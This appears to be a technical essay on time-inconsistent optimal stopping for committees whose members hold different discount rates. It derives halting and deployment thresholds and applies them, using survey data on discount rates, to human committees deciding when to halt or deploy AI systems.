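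Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Equilibria of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion Processes*, trace the problem to the automatic tie inside the stopping region. The definition rules out waiting too long but not halting too early. They and others therefore call the rules that satisfy it mild equilibria, as do Deng and colleagues in their published abstract.

The problem arises partly because the model uses continuous time. A committee that meets once a week waits a week if it does not halt today, and the next subsection shows that in the example, waiting a week at 80 is better than halting immediately. Such a committee would not keep to a threshold of 80, so the range of mild equilibria does not imply that real committees will halt projects at almost any point.

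### Testing a rule with a short delay

Christensen and Lindensjö proposed a stricter definition in 2018. Suppose a planner inside the stopping region waits for a short time ε whatever happens, and then goes back to the rule. In a weak equilibrium, the gain from this delay, divided by ε, must not stay positive as ε shrinks to zero. Formally, for every x in R,

lim inf (1/ε) [ φ(g(x)) − ∫ φ( E[ e^(−rτ_ε) g(X_{τ_ε}) ] ) dF(r) ] ≥ 0 as ε → 0,

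where τ_ε is the first date, from ε onwards, on which the state is in R. Outside R the condition is the same as before, so every weak equilibrium is also mild.

To see why high thresholds fail, consider how the value of the rule changes with the state near a threshold a. Below a, the committee halts and gets K − x, so each unit by which the state rises costs one unit of payoff. Above a, the committee waits. With a plain average and the discount factors from the example, a one-unit rise then lowers the value by

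1.5 (K − a) / a.

At a threshold of 80, this is 20 × 1.5/80, or 0.375. If the state falls by one unit during the delay, the committee gains 1, but if it rises by one, the committee loses only 0.375. The value of the rule therefore has a kink at 80, and random movement there benefits the committee on average.

Over a time ε, the state typically moves by σ√ε, where σ here is 24.5% of 80, or about 19.6. The average gain from the kink is

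(1 − 0.375) × 19.6 × √(ε / 2π).

Delay also causes a loss, but the loss is proportional to ε. While the state is below 80, the committee loses 0.9 a year by discounting a payoff of 20 at an average of 4.5%, and 4 a year because the state drifts upwards. The state spends about half of a short delay below 80, so the committee loses roughly 2.45 a year. Waiting for a week gains about 0.68 and loses about 0.05, while waiting for a day gains 0.26 and loses less than 0.01. The gain is proportional to √ε, which shrinks more slowly than ε, so the net gain per unit of time grows without limit as the delay gets shorter.

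The same argument rules out every threshold above 60 (up to K), because 1.5(100 − a)/a is below 1 for all of them. At 60 the ratio equals 1 and the kink disappears, which economists call smooth pasting. Below 60 the ratio is greater than 1, so the value of waiting falls faster than the payoff from stopping as the state rises. Planners just above such a threshold would rather stop, so the rule is not even a mild equilibrium, which leaves 60 as the only threshold that passes both tests.

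For other diffusions, let s_r(a) be the proportional rate at which a member's valuation falls as the state rises above a threshold a. In the example it is 1/a for the patient member and 2/a for the impatient one. The kink disappears where

(K − a*) × ∫ s_r(a*) dF(r) = 1,

and the next section solves this equation. The attitude function does not appear in it. Near the moment of stopping every member's valuation is close to K − a, so φ multiplies all of their small gains and losses by the same number, φ′(K − a), which then cancels.

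The average kink disappears at 60, but the members still disagree there. A week's delay gains the patient member about 0.27 and loses the impatient member the same amount. A plain average leaves out this disagreement. With a concave φ, the disagreement counts as a further loss from delay, and with a convex φ, it counts as a gain. The effect depends on the square of the members' gains and losses, so it is proportional to ε, like the ordinary loss from waiting, and a sufficiently convex φ could make it outweigh that loss. This is why Deng and colleagues assume that φ is concave or linear when they prove that a* is a weak equilibrium.

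A rule can be a weak equilibrium even when every short delay would be beneficial. This happens if the gain from delay is positive but shrinks faster than the length of the delay, ε, so their ratio tends to zero. Bayraktar and colleagues compare this to a point where a curve is flat without being at its maximum. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou ruled out such cases in *Equilibrium concepts for time-inconsistent stopping problems in continuous time* (2019) by defining a strong equilibrium, in which no sufficiently short delay is beneficial from any state in the region. The threshold of 60 meets this standard when φ is linear, since a week's delay there leaves the planner about 0.05 worse off on balance.

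### When a* is the best equilibrium

A best equilibrium has to be worth at least as much as every other one from every starting state. This is a lot to ask, because a rule that suits a committee whose project is doing badly might not suit one whose project is doing well. Deng and colleagues prove that a* meets the standard among mild equilibria if the following conditions hold:

- The drift μ is never negative, so the project's measure has no tendency to fall.
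- The rate s_r(a) does not increase as the threshold a rises, and it is higher for members with higher discount rates.
- φ is smooth and strictly increasing, and xφ′(x) never decreases as x rises.

The condition on drift ensures that every equilibrium has a single threshold. Suppose a stopping region had a gap, so that the committee halted at 40 and at 60 but waited in between. Waiting in the gap would delay the payoff without raising it on average, because the state does not tend to fall. A planner in the gap would therefore stop, so no equilibrium can have such a gap.

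The rate s_r(a) meets the requirements when the state is a geometric Brownian motion, as in the example. Deng and colleagues verify the same for Bessel processes, which describe how far a particle moving randomly in several dimensions is from its starting point. The link between s_r(a) and the discount rate holds for any diffusion of this kind, because a higher rate always reduces a delayed payoff more. But the requirement that s_r(a) not increase with a does restrict the project.

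The condition on φ limits how far the planner may favour the impatient. The quantity xφ′(x) measures how much a 1% rise in a member's valuation adds to the planner's total. The condition therefore requires a 1% rise to count at least as much for a member with a high valuation as for one with a low valuation. A plain average, a square root and any convex φ all meet it. A logarithm only just meets it, because it gives a 1% rise the same weight at every valuation. The exponential form φ(x) = −e^(−px) fails once valuations exceed 1/p. Negative powers such as φ(x) = −1/x also fail, although a remark in the preprint lists them as qualifying.

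Changes in the members' valuations should be measured in percentages. For example, raising the threshold from 62 to 63 lowers the payoff from 38 to 37, or by 2.6%. It also brings the halt forward, which adds 1.6% to the patient member's valuation and 3.3% to the impatient member's. On balance, the patient member's valuation falls by 1.1% and the impatient member's rises by 0.5%, and these percentages are the same from every starting state above 63.

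A planner with a logarithmic φ weighs the two percentages equally and prefers the lower threshold. A planner who uses a plain average or a square root gives more weight to the patient member's loss, and so also prefers the lower threshold. The general proof works the same way. Above a*, raising the threshold lowers the members' valuations in percentage terms on average, the patient members lose most, and the condition on φ ensures that the planner gives their losses at least equal weight. Every increase beyond a* therefore makes the rule worse, whatever the starting state.

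The argument fails with φ(x) = −1/x. The planner still prefers a threshold of 62 from states just above 63, but it prefers 63 from states above about 125, where the impatient member's valuation is less than half the patient member's, so neither threshold is better from every starting state. Deng and colleagues construct other cases, with a φ that is flat above a certain level, in which the best equilibrium lies above the lowest one or does not exist.

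Bayraktar and colleagues give more general results for one person with a falling discount rate, or a committee that uses a plain average. They report that a best mild equilibrium exists under broad assumptions and consists of the states common to all mild equilibria. They prove that it is also a weak equilibrium, and a strong one under a further condition. In the halting example, the states common to all the equilibria are those up to 60.

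### What is known about existence

Outside the halting model, it is less clear whether a committee has any rule it can keep to other than stopping at once. A one-dimensional diffusion always has a mild equilibrium, because stopping everywhere qualifies, but it may have no weak equilibrium, as the 2018 paper on the failure of smooth pasting showed.

Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, define a solution that exists whatever the decision-maker's preferences are at each date. They call a stopping time approachable if, at every earlier moment, waiting until some later time, up to and including the stopping time itself, is at least as good as stopping immediately. The later of two approachable times is also approachable, and so is the limit of a rising sequence of them. So there is a latest approachable time, which they call the sophisticated time. The definition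 also covers a planner with a curved φ.

This generality has a drawback, which one of the paper's examples shows. A decision-maker can stop at any of the dates 0 to 5. At date 0, stopping at date 1 looks best, and later dates look steadily worse. At dates 1, 2 and 3 the decision-maker wants to stop as late as possible, and at date 4 wants to stop immediately. A decision-maker at date 0 who works backwards will see that waiting leads to stopping at date 4. Stopping at once is worth 4 to them and stopping at date 4 is worth only 2, so they stop at once. The sophisticated time is nevertheless date 4, because the definition allows the decision-maker at date 0 to wait for a stop at date 1 that will never happen.

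Jin and Yang defend their solution by pointing out that it never moves later when the final deadline moves earlier, whereas a solution found by working backwards can. This property is reasonable to want, but it is hard to see why a committee should wait for a decision it knows its successors will not make.

This difficulty does not arise for a committee that uses a plain average. Jin and Yang prove that when discounting over a long delay is no heavier than discounting over its parts in succession, as is always true of an average of constant rates, the sophisticated time is, at every earlier moment, the best choice among all times no later than it. The planner is therefore waiting for something that will actually happen. In the halting example with φ(x) = x, the sophisticated time is when the state first falls to 60. They also show that one can find the sophisticated time by taking the date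 on which a naive planner would stop, making that date the new deadline, and repeating. With other preferences, even infinitely many rounds can end at a date that an earlier planner would refuse to wait for.

Weak equilibria have also become easier to establish. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Local $W_p^{2,1}$ convergence of penalization for time-inconsistent stopping problems*, observe that most earlier proofs covered only particular examples, and they give a more general sufficient condition. They replace the planner who stops immediately in the stopping region with one who stops there at a random time, at an average rate of N per year. This smooths the boundary between stopping and waiting, which makes the equations easier to solve. If the solutions remain suitably bounded as N grows, some of them converge to a solution of the equations for a weak equilibrium.

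They test the method on an owner who gives equal weight to discount rates of 5% and 8% a year and must decide when to sell an asset. The price drifts upwards by 2% a year with a volatility of 10%, and selling costs 10. In equilibrium, the owner sells when the price reaches about 17.2. With only the 5% rate, the owner would wait for 20, and with only the 8% rate, for about 15.6.

Luo and Yu's condition must be checked for each problem, and it assumes that the randomised version has a solution for every large N. Their objective covers the plain average of the members' valuations but not a curved φ applied to each of them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a broader existence theorem in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, but it applies to decisions that the planner adjusts continuously, such as how fast to spend, and the planner may have to randomise. The halting model remains the main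 case in which a weak equilibrium is known to exist for a committee that faces a single irreversible step and uses a curved φ.

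## How the halting point moves with the members' weights

In the halting model, the threshold solves an equation that contains the weights F but not the attitude function φ. Solving it shows how far the halting point moves when a committee gives more weight to its impatient members. It also shows when a planner could get the same effect by choosing a different φ.

### The threshold formula

Deng and colleagues solve the equation for a project whose value x follows a geometric Brownian motion. Each year x drifts upwards by a fraction μ of its current value, and its volatility σ is also measured as a fraction of that value. Halting yields K − x.

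The first step is to find how a member with discount rate r values one unit that arrives when the project's value falls from x to a. Call this expected discount factor u(x). Nobody receives anything while the committee waits, so u has to grow at the rate r on average to make up for the delay. In symbols,

½σ²x²u″ + μxu′ = ru.

Trying a solution of the form u = (a/x)^f gives a quadratic equation, ½σ²f(f + 1) − μf = r. Its positive root is

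f(r) = √( (μ/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² ) + μ/σ² − ½.

When the project's value rises by 1%, the halt moves further away, and a member with discount rate r values the halt about f(r) per cent less. More impatient members discount the delay more heavily, so f rises with r.

The rate at which a member's valuation falls as x rises above a is therefore f(r)/a. Write m for the average of f(r) across the members, using the weights F. The kink in the committee's valuation disappears where (K − a*) × m/a* = 1, which gives

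a* = K × m / (1 + m).

A member deciding alone would use the same formula with their own f(r) in place of m. Each member's f(r) therefore equals a/(K − a) at the point where that member would halt, and the committee's ratio is the weighted average of the members' ratios. If the members answered honestly, a chair could work out the committee's threshold by asking each of them at what value they would give up on the project, without mentioning discount rates.

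### Moving weight between two members

If K is 1, the drift is 2% and the volatility is 20%, the formula simplifies to f(r) = √(50r). A patient member who discounts at 1% has an f of 0.71 and would halt at 0.41, while an impatient member who discounts at 8% has an f of 2 and would halt at 0.67.

The table shows the committee's threshold as weight shifts from one member to the other. The last column gives the median time for a project worth 1 today to reach the threshold.

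| Weight on the impatient member | m | Threshold | Median time until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.41 | 43 years |
| 25% | 1.03 | 0.51 | 25 years |
| 50% | 1.35 | 0.58 | 17 years |
| 75% | 1.68 | 0.63 | 12 years |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 9 years |

In this model, the patient member prefers to halt later, because halting is worth more the further the project's value has fallen and the patient member is more willing to wait for that. The model includes no harm that occurs after the decision, so a patient member has no reason to halt early.

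The first 25 points of weight on the impatient member raise the threshold by 0.09, and the last 25 raise it by 0.04. A small weight given to an impatient newcomer on a patient committee moves the threshold about three times as far as the same weight given to a patient newcomer on an impatient one.

A committee might prefer to average its members' discount rates and then act as one person with the average rate. With equal weights that rate is 4.5%, f is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.60 instead of 0.58. The thresholds differ because f is concave. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 4.5% adds 0.79 to f, while raising it from 4.5% to 8% adds only 0.5, so the average of the two members' f values is lower than f at their average rate. The committee has the same threshold as a single person who discounts at 3.7%, and its median wait is 17 years, compared with 14 at the averaged rate. This fits the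 earlier finding that disagreement makes a group more patient.

The same gap appears for any geometric Brownian motion, because f is always a square root plus a constant. It also appears for the three-dimensional Bessel process, the other process that Deng and colleagues solve explicitly. There the weights affect the threshold only through the average of √(2r), and √(2r) is also concave in r.

The threshold is just as sensitive to the members' shared assumptions about the project. Raising the volatility from 20% to 30% lowers the equal-weight threshold from 0.58 to 0.40, slightly more than giving the patient member all the weight would. A more volatile project is more likely to drop sharply in value soon, so there is more reason to wait before halting. Members who disagree about volatility could therefore differ as much over when to halt as members whose discount rates are 1% and 8%.

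### Why the attitude function drops out

Deng and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium is the same for every attitude function φ for which xφ′(x) never decreases as x rises. A planner with a square-root φ and a planner who takes a plain average therefore get the same threshold, even though the first cares more about the impatient member. A chair who wants the committee to halt earlier has to change F, because changing φ within this class has no effect.

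This is surprising, since φ clearly affects the plans that a committee would make in advance. Suppose that the committee with equal weights could bind itself today to a single threshold. The best choice would depend on φ and on the project's current value:

| Project's value today | Plain average | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

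When the project is worth 2, a halt is far off and the two members value it very differently, so it matters how the planner treats the difference. As the project's value falls, both valuations approach the immediate payoff, which is the same for everyone, and the three columns meet at about 0.58.

The logarithm is a special case. A planner with a logarithmic φ maximises

ln(K − a) + m × ln(a/x).

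The project's current value x adds the same amount to this total whatever the threshold a is, so the best a does not depend on x. This planner chooses a* at the start and never wants to revise it. The other planners in the class favour the impatient member less, so they start with lower thresholds and raise them as the project declines until they reach a*.

The class does not cover every φ that favours the impatient, but φ has to be extreme before it moves the lowest equilibrium. Take φ(x) = −x^(−p), which violates the condition for every positive p. In the example, 0.58 remains the lowest equilibrium threshold until p reaches about 7.6. At that value, if one member's valuation is half another's, the planner counts an extra unit for the first member almost 400 times as heavily as one for the second. At smaller values of p, the only change is that 0.58 is no longer the best equilibrium from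 every starting state, as described earlier for −1/x.

The result also assumes that the committee reaches its best equilibrium, which adjusting a first plan step by step does not guarantee.

### When the planner ignores valuations above a cap

Deng and colleagues test the limits of their result with the function φ(x) = min(x, α). A planner who uses it counts each member's valuation only up to the cap α. This would suit someone who wants every member to get an adequate outcome and does not care how much more anyone gets. Patient members have the highest valuations, so the cap affects them first.

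In the example with equal weights, halting at 0.575 (the threshold before rounding) gives a payoff of 0.425. A cap at or above 0.425 changes nothing, even though the function does not meet the condition on xφ′(x). This shows that the condition, though sufficient for the result, is not necessary.

A cap of 0.4 does change the threshold. Suppose the project is worth 0.6, so halting now gives both members 0.4. Waiting until the project is worth 0.575 is worth 0.412 to the patient member and 0.390 to the impatient one. The average is 0.401, so a planner without a cap waits. A planner with the cap counts the patient member's 0.412 as 0.4, gets an average of 0.395, and halts. Under the cap, the best equilibrium is to halt at 0.6.

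Deng and colleagues show that when K is 1, the best threshold is 1 − α for any cap between the payoff at which the most impatient member would halt alone and the payoff at the uncapped threshold. In the example, these payoffs are 0.333 and 0.425. Lowering the cap within this range makes the committee halt earlier, as one would expect from a planner who gives less weight to the patient members.

The weights have no effect on the threshold in this range. If the impatient member has only 10% of the weight, the committee would halt at 0.46 without a cap, but with a cap of 0.4 it still halts at 0.6. When the project is worth 0.6, the planner sees no benefit from waiting for the patient member and a loss for the impatient one, so even a small weight on that loss is enough to make the committee halt. F and φ have switched roles.

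Lower caps break the link between the best equilibrium and the lowest one. Suppose that one member does not discount at all, the other discounts at 8%, and the cap is 0.3. The project's value is certain to fall to any given level eventually, so halting at a threshold a is worth the full 1 − a to the first member, however long it takes. For every threshold up to 0.7, this is at least 0.3, and the planner counts it as 0.3. The planner therefore ranks these thresholds only by the impatient member's valuation, and the best equilibrium is that member's own choice, 0.67. Without the cap, equal weights would have given 0.5.

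The lowest equilibrium threshold in this case is 0.63. Between 0.63 and 0.7, halting is worth at least 0.3, which the planner counts as exactly 0.3. Waiting for 0.63 is also worth at least 0.3 to both members, so the planner is content to wait in these states. But from higher states, the impatient member would be better off with a threshold of 0.67. According to Deng and colleagues, this is the first known case in which the best equilibrium does not consist of the states common to all equilibria, whereas for a single person with a falling discount rate it does.

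In their third example, the cap is 0.25, and the members have equal weights and f values of 1 and 2. This is the previous section's committee, whose members discount at 1% and 8%, with K rescaled from 100 to 1. The lowest equilibrium threshold is 0.576. The planner values this rule and a higher threshold as follows.

| Project's value today | Halt at 0.576 | Halt at 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.235 | 0.241 |
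| 2 | 0.079 | 0.074 |

Starting from a state of 0.8, the patient member's valuation is above the cap under both rules, so the planner follows the impatient member and prefers a threshold of 0.667. Starting from 2, neither valuation is near the cap, so the planner takes both into account and prefers 0.576. No threshold is best from both states, so there is no best equilibrium. The committee's choice of rule would depend on how well the project was doing at the time.

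Deng and colleagues find another case with no best equilibrium when the project's value follows a three-dimensional Bessel process. Under that process, any best equilibrium is the lowest one, so the reversal in the second example depends on how the project's value moves as well as on the cap.

### The discount rates that people report

Within the class of attitude functions for which φ drops out, the result depends only on F, which in turn depends on the discount rates people hold. Most of the evidence on these rates comes from economists. Deng and colleagues cite the survey in Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001), which covered 2,160 economists. Freeman and Groom report in *Positively gamma discounting* (2014) that the answers ranged from −3% to 27%. They also point out that the question asked for a "real interest rate" for climate projects and invited rough guesses, so respondents may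 have understood it in different ways.

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists who had published on discounting more precise questions. The rates that 181 of them recommended for long-term public projects averaged 2.27%, with a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points and a range from 0 to 10%. The survey asked separately about pure time preference, which leaves out the expectation that people will be richer later. The average answer was 1.10%, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero.

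Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) surveyed a broader group of highly ranked economists in 2021 for *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*. Those who wanted to adjust discount rates to a project's risk recommended an average rate of 2.28% for climate projects, with a standard deviation of 2.22 percentage points.

The threshold formula requires the whole distribution of rates, so the table assumes a gamma distribution, the shape Weitzman chose, with the reported mean and standard deviation. The table gives every respondent equal weight. The project is the same as before.

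| Survey | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Threshold for the group | Threshold at the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | 3.96% | 2.94 | 0.568 | 0.585 |
| Drupp and colleagues, recommended rate | 2.27% | 1.62 | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| Gollier and colleagues, climate rate | 2.28% | 2.22 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
| Drupp and colleagues, pure time preference | 1.10% | 1.47 | 0.377 | 0.426 |

The group threshold in the last row is probably slightly too high, because more experts chose rates near zero than a gamma distribution implies. Freeman and Groom fitted a gamma distribution to only the positive answers from Weitzman's economists, which gives a threshold of 0.575. An equal split between 1% and 8% gives the same threshold, so the two-member committee is a reasonable approximation of the economics profession in 2001.

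Few respondents to the newer surveys would recommend a social discount rate of 8%, but Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, estimate rates of around 8% for advanced countries and 10% for healthy developing ones.

A committee may also have more room for compromise than the spread of preferred rates suggests. Drupp and colleagues asked their experts for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. A committee of these experts would halt the example project at the same threshold, 0.5, whether it adopted 2% or weighted all their recommended rates.

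### Dispersion compared with a shift in weight

The spread of the members' rates modestly affects the threshold. The surveys by Drupp et al. and Gollier et al. found nearly the same average rate but different spreads, and the resulting thresholds differ by only 0.012. Replacing each group with one person who discounts at the group's average rate raises the threshold by 0.016 to 0.029 for the full discount rates, and by 0.049 for pure time preference.

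A committee's choice of weights usually matters more than whether it averages its members' discount rates or their valuations. In the two-member example, moving all the weight from one member to the other changes the threshold by 0.25. Ignoring the disagreement and using the averaged rate of 4.5% has the same effect as raising the impatient member's weight from 50% to only 61%.

In climate policy the order is reversed. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon. The survey recorded attitudes to time and risk as index scores, which they converted into rates by matching them to the range of answers in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. They got $30.5 a tonne when they calculated the damage separately for each person's preferences and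 then averaged the results, but $5.4 when they averaged the preferences first.

Changing the countries' weights affected the estimate less than accounting for differences between people, which multiplied it by 5.6. Counting every country equally raised the estimate from $30.5 to $34.0, weighting countries by economic output raised it to $43.1, and giving extra weight to poor countries raised it to $55.4, which is still less than double.

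A very patient person can have less influence in the halting problem than in the carbon dioxide problem. Carbon dioxide causes damage for centuries, so someone who hardly discounts the future can put a very high value on preventing it. A few such people pull the average far above the median, which was $7. In the halting problem, a member's contribution to m cannot fall below zero, however patient the member is. If a member with a discount rate of zero has weight w, the committee's m is 1 − w times what it would be without that member. This limits the effect of extreme patience, and therefore of dispersion.

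For the same reason, it matters less here why respondents gave different answers. Freeman and Groom note that the answers may express ethical views, in which case the spread is real disagreement and asking more people will not reduce it. If the answers are instead forecasts of future interest rates, most of the spread is error that averaging removes. The estimated cost of carbon is three times as high under the first reading as under the second. For the example project, reading the answers to Weitzman's survey as forecasts would move the threshold only from 0.568 to about 0.585.

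Disagreements among very patient people are an exception, because the square root in f is steepest near zero. A person who discounts at 8% would halt at 0.67, one at 2% would halt at 0.50, and one at 0.5% would halt at 0.33. A person with a rate of zero has a threshold of zero and would never halt. Raising the rate from zero to 0.5% therefore moves the threshold twice as far as raising it from 2% to 8%.

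People disagree in that range. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the questions from the economists' survey to philosophers who had written on discounting. The two groups recommended the same average discount rate, 2.27%, although only 11 philosophers gave a rate. The philosophers' median rate of pure time preference in the climate calculations was lower, at 0.075% against 0.5% for the economists. The threshold for the example project is 0.16 at the philosophers' median and 0.33 at the economists'.

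A committee would therefore have to decide which kind of discount rate to use before debating its members' weights. If the payoff from halting is money, the full discount rate is appropriate, because an extra dollar matters less to people who are richer. If the payoff is measured in wellbeing, only pure time preference should count. For the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues, this choice alone moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.38.

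### The rates of people who decide on AI

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the discount rates of the executives, board members or officials who decide whether AI projects continue. The nearest evidence concerns the effective altruism movement, which includes many people who work on AI safety. *Time preferences for impact in the EA community* reports a survey of 377 people on how they weigh helping someone today against helping someone in the future, leaving aside which is easier. About 44% were roughly indifferent, however far in the future the other person lived. Another 25% preferred to help people now and valued later benefits less, and 17% favoured the present generation over later ones but were indifferent to timing within a generation.

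These answers are categories rather than discount rates, and few of the respondents are likely to have authority over an AI project. Still, the answers suggest that a committee drawn from this group could include many members with rates close to zero. If such members had 44% of the weight and the rest of the committee had the rates that Drupp and colleagues found, the threshold for the example project would fall from 0.50 to 0.36.

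Economists' rates may also be a poor guide because they depend on expectations that AI could change. The Ramsey rule, a common formula, sets the discount rate equal to pure time preference plus expected growth in consumption multiplied by a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The averages in the survey by Drupp and colleagues are 1.10% for pure time preference, 1.7% for growth and 1.35 for the multiplier, which gives a rate of about 3.4%. A member who used the same formula and the other two averages but expected AI to raise growth to 5% would get a rate of about 7.9%, and would halt the example project at 0.66 instead of 0.57. A belief about growth can look like impatience, just as a belief about risk can. Most of the surveyed experts did not follow the formula exactly, and their recommended rates were lower on average than the formula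 implies.

The risk of extinction can also raise a person's discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that this risk is an unavoidable part of the rate, since a benefit is worthless if nobody is left to enjoy it. By having children, people can partly or fully offset the effect of their own mortality risk on the rate, depending on how much they care about their descendants, but extinction would kill the descendants too. In the paper's model, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

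A committee that took its members' stated rates at face value could count this risk twice. A member who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might include the danger in their estimate of the value of finishing the project, and also discount at a higher rate for the same reason. In the halting model, both adjustments favour an earlier halt, the first by lowering the project's value and the second by raising the threshold.

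## Deployment as the final step, with benefits and harms that come later

In the halting model, the committee's final step is to end a project. A committee that oversees an AI system also has to decide when to deploy it. Making deployment the final step changes the mathematics little if all members assign it the same value on the day it happens. But members with different discount rates will rarely agree on that value, because most of the benefits and harms come later.

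### A deployment threshold

Let x be the estimated value of deploying a system. This estimate rises and falls as test results come in and customers' needs change. Deployment costs I, so its payoff is x − I. As before, x follows a geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ, but the committee now waits to deploy until x rises to a threshold a.

A member with discount rate r values one unit that arrives when x first reaches a at (x/a)^γ, where γ is the positive root of ½σ²γ(γ − 1) + μγ = r:

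γ(r) = √( (μ/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² ) + ½ − μ/σ².

More impatient members have a higher γ. Raising the threshold by 1% takes about γ per cent off a member's valuation, because the payoff comes later, and adds about a/(a − I) per cent, because the payoff is larger. The two balance at

a = I × γ / (γ − 1).

For a committee, m, the average of γ across members, replaces γ, so a* = I × m/(m − 1). Luo and Yu reach the same formula for two discount rates. As in the halting model, a* does not depend on the attitude function φ.

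A single member has a threshold only if γ is above 1, which requires a discount rate above the drift. The drift in the halting example was 2%, and a member who discounts at 1% would never deploy a system whose value grows that fast. The next example therefore has no drift, with volatility at 20% and I at 1. The last column gives the chance that a system now worth its cost ever reaches the threshold.

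| Weight on the impatient member (8%) | m | Threshold | Chance of ever deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 27% |
| 25% | 1.66 | 2.50 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.04 | 49% |
| 75% | 2.26 | 1.79 | 56% |
| 100% | 2.56 | 1.64 | 61% |

The patient member waits until the value is almost four times the cost, while the impatient one is willing to deploy at 1.64 times. With equal weights, the committee deploys when the value is about twice the cost, which is close to the threshold in McDonald and Siegel's rule for business investment.

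Impatience brings the final step forward in both models. Here that step is deployment instead of a halt, so the impatient member who looked cautious in the halting model now looks bold.

With a plain average, this threshold is a weak equilibrium if every member's discount rate exceeds the drift. Below the threshold, the value of waiting is a convex curve that touches the straight line x − I only at a*, so planners there prefer to wait. Above it, a short delay gains μx a year from the drift and loses r̄(x − I) a year from discounting, where r̄ is the average discount rate. At a*, the loss is larger than the gain if r̄ exceeds μm, which it does because the equation for γ makes μγ less than r for every member whose γ is above 1. At higher values of x, the gap is even larger.

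### Two patterns of benefit and harm

Suppose one system would bring benefits of 1 a year for 20 years and then cause a harm of 30 in year 40. For example, it might save a lot of work at first while people slowly lose the ability to manage without it. A second system would cause an expected harm of 20 on release, perhaps through misuse, and then bring benefits of 1 a year forever. The table shows what each system is worth on the day of deployment.

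| | Patient member (1%) | Impatient member (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of 1 a year for 20 years | +18.1 | +10.0 |
| Harm of 30 in year 40 | −20.1 | −1.2 |
| **Late harm: total** | **−2.0** | **+8.8** |
| Harm of 20 on release | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Benefits of 1 a year for ever | +100.0 | +12.5 |
| **Immediate harm: total** | **+80.0** | **−7.5** |

The patient member opposes the first system, whose harm comes late, and the impatient member opposes the second, whose harm is immediate. Anyone who discounts at less than about 1.3% would reject the first, and anyone who discounts at more than 5% would reject the second. The more patient member is therefore the more cautious one only when the harms come late.

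Many technologies combine the two patterns. If the first system also caused a harm of 5 on release, it would be worth −7.0 to a member who discounts at 1%, +3.8 at 8% and −1.0 at 25%. The most patient and most impatient members would both vote against it, for different reasons, and those in between would vote for it. A chair could not then infer how cautious members are from how patient they are.

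Late harms can also make a committee reverse its view on whether to deploy at all. With equal weights and a plain average, the committee values the system with the late harm at +3.4 and would deploy it today. But it would reject a plan to deploy the same system in 25 years, because, discounted to today, the patient member's loss would be worth 1.5 and the impatient member's gain only 1.2. After 25 years the committee would favour deployment again, so if it had set its policy decades ahead, it would have prohibited a deployment it now approved.

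All this assumes that deployment is final. If the company could prevent the harm by withdrawing the system in year 20, both members would support deploying it now and withdrawing it then, because the system would have no benefits left by then. Late harms therefore count against deployment mainly where withdrawal would not work, as with published model weights.

### A threshold that depends on φ

Deng and colleagues assume that stopping is worth the same to every member, so their threshold equation does not cover these systems. The condition below extends their argument and does not appear in their paper.

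Write G_r(x) for the value of deploying in state x to a member with discount rate r. Before the state reaches the threshold a, the rule is worth (x/a)^γ(r) × G_r(a) to that member. At x = a, waiting and deploying are worth the same, but their values change with x at different rates: γ(r)G_r(a)/a for waiting and G_r′(a) for deploying. A small change in a member's valuation counts in proportion to φ′(G_r(a)), so the kink in the planner's total disappears where

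∫ φ′(G_r(a)) × [ G_r′(a) − γ(r) G_r(a)/a ] dF(r) = 0.

If all members put the same value on deployment, φ′ cancels as before. Otherwise the planner evaluates φ′ at each member's own value, so the threshold depends on φ.

To apply the condition to the two systems, let x be the yearly benefit, with no trend and 20% volatility, and assume that the harms stay fixed and committee members have equal weights. The table compares a plain average with the concave function φ(v) = −e^(−0.02v), which doubles the weight on a member's gains each time that member's valuation falls by about 35.

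| Yearly benefit at which deployment takes place | Patient alone | Impatient alone | Committee, plain average | Committee, concave φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late harm | 4.14 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Immediate harm | 0.75 | 2.62 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The condition is necessary for a weak equilibrium but not sufficient. The committee thresholds in the table also meet the other requirements.

At a yearly benefit of 1, the committee waits in both cases because the benefit might still fall, even though the average value of deploying is positive (+3.4 and +36.3).

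The concave φ delays deployment in both cases. It gives more weight to the member who values deployment less, who is also the one who wants to wait. This is the patient member when the harm is late and the impatient member when it is immediate. In the halting model, adjusting φ within a broad class did not change the outcome. Here, a chair who wants the committee to be more careful can choose a more concave φ without knowing which members are patient.

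The size of the effect depends on how far apart the members' valuations are. With the late harm, the valuations are about 7 and 14 at the threshold, and the patient member's gains count only 1.14 times as much as the impatient member's. With the immediate harm, the valuations are about 239 and 12, and the impatient member's gains count over 90 times as much, so the committee does almost exactly what the impatient member wants.

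### When no threshold works

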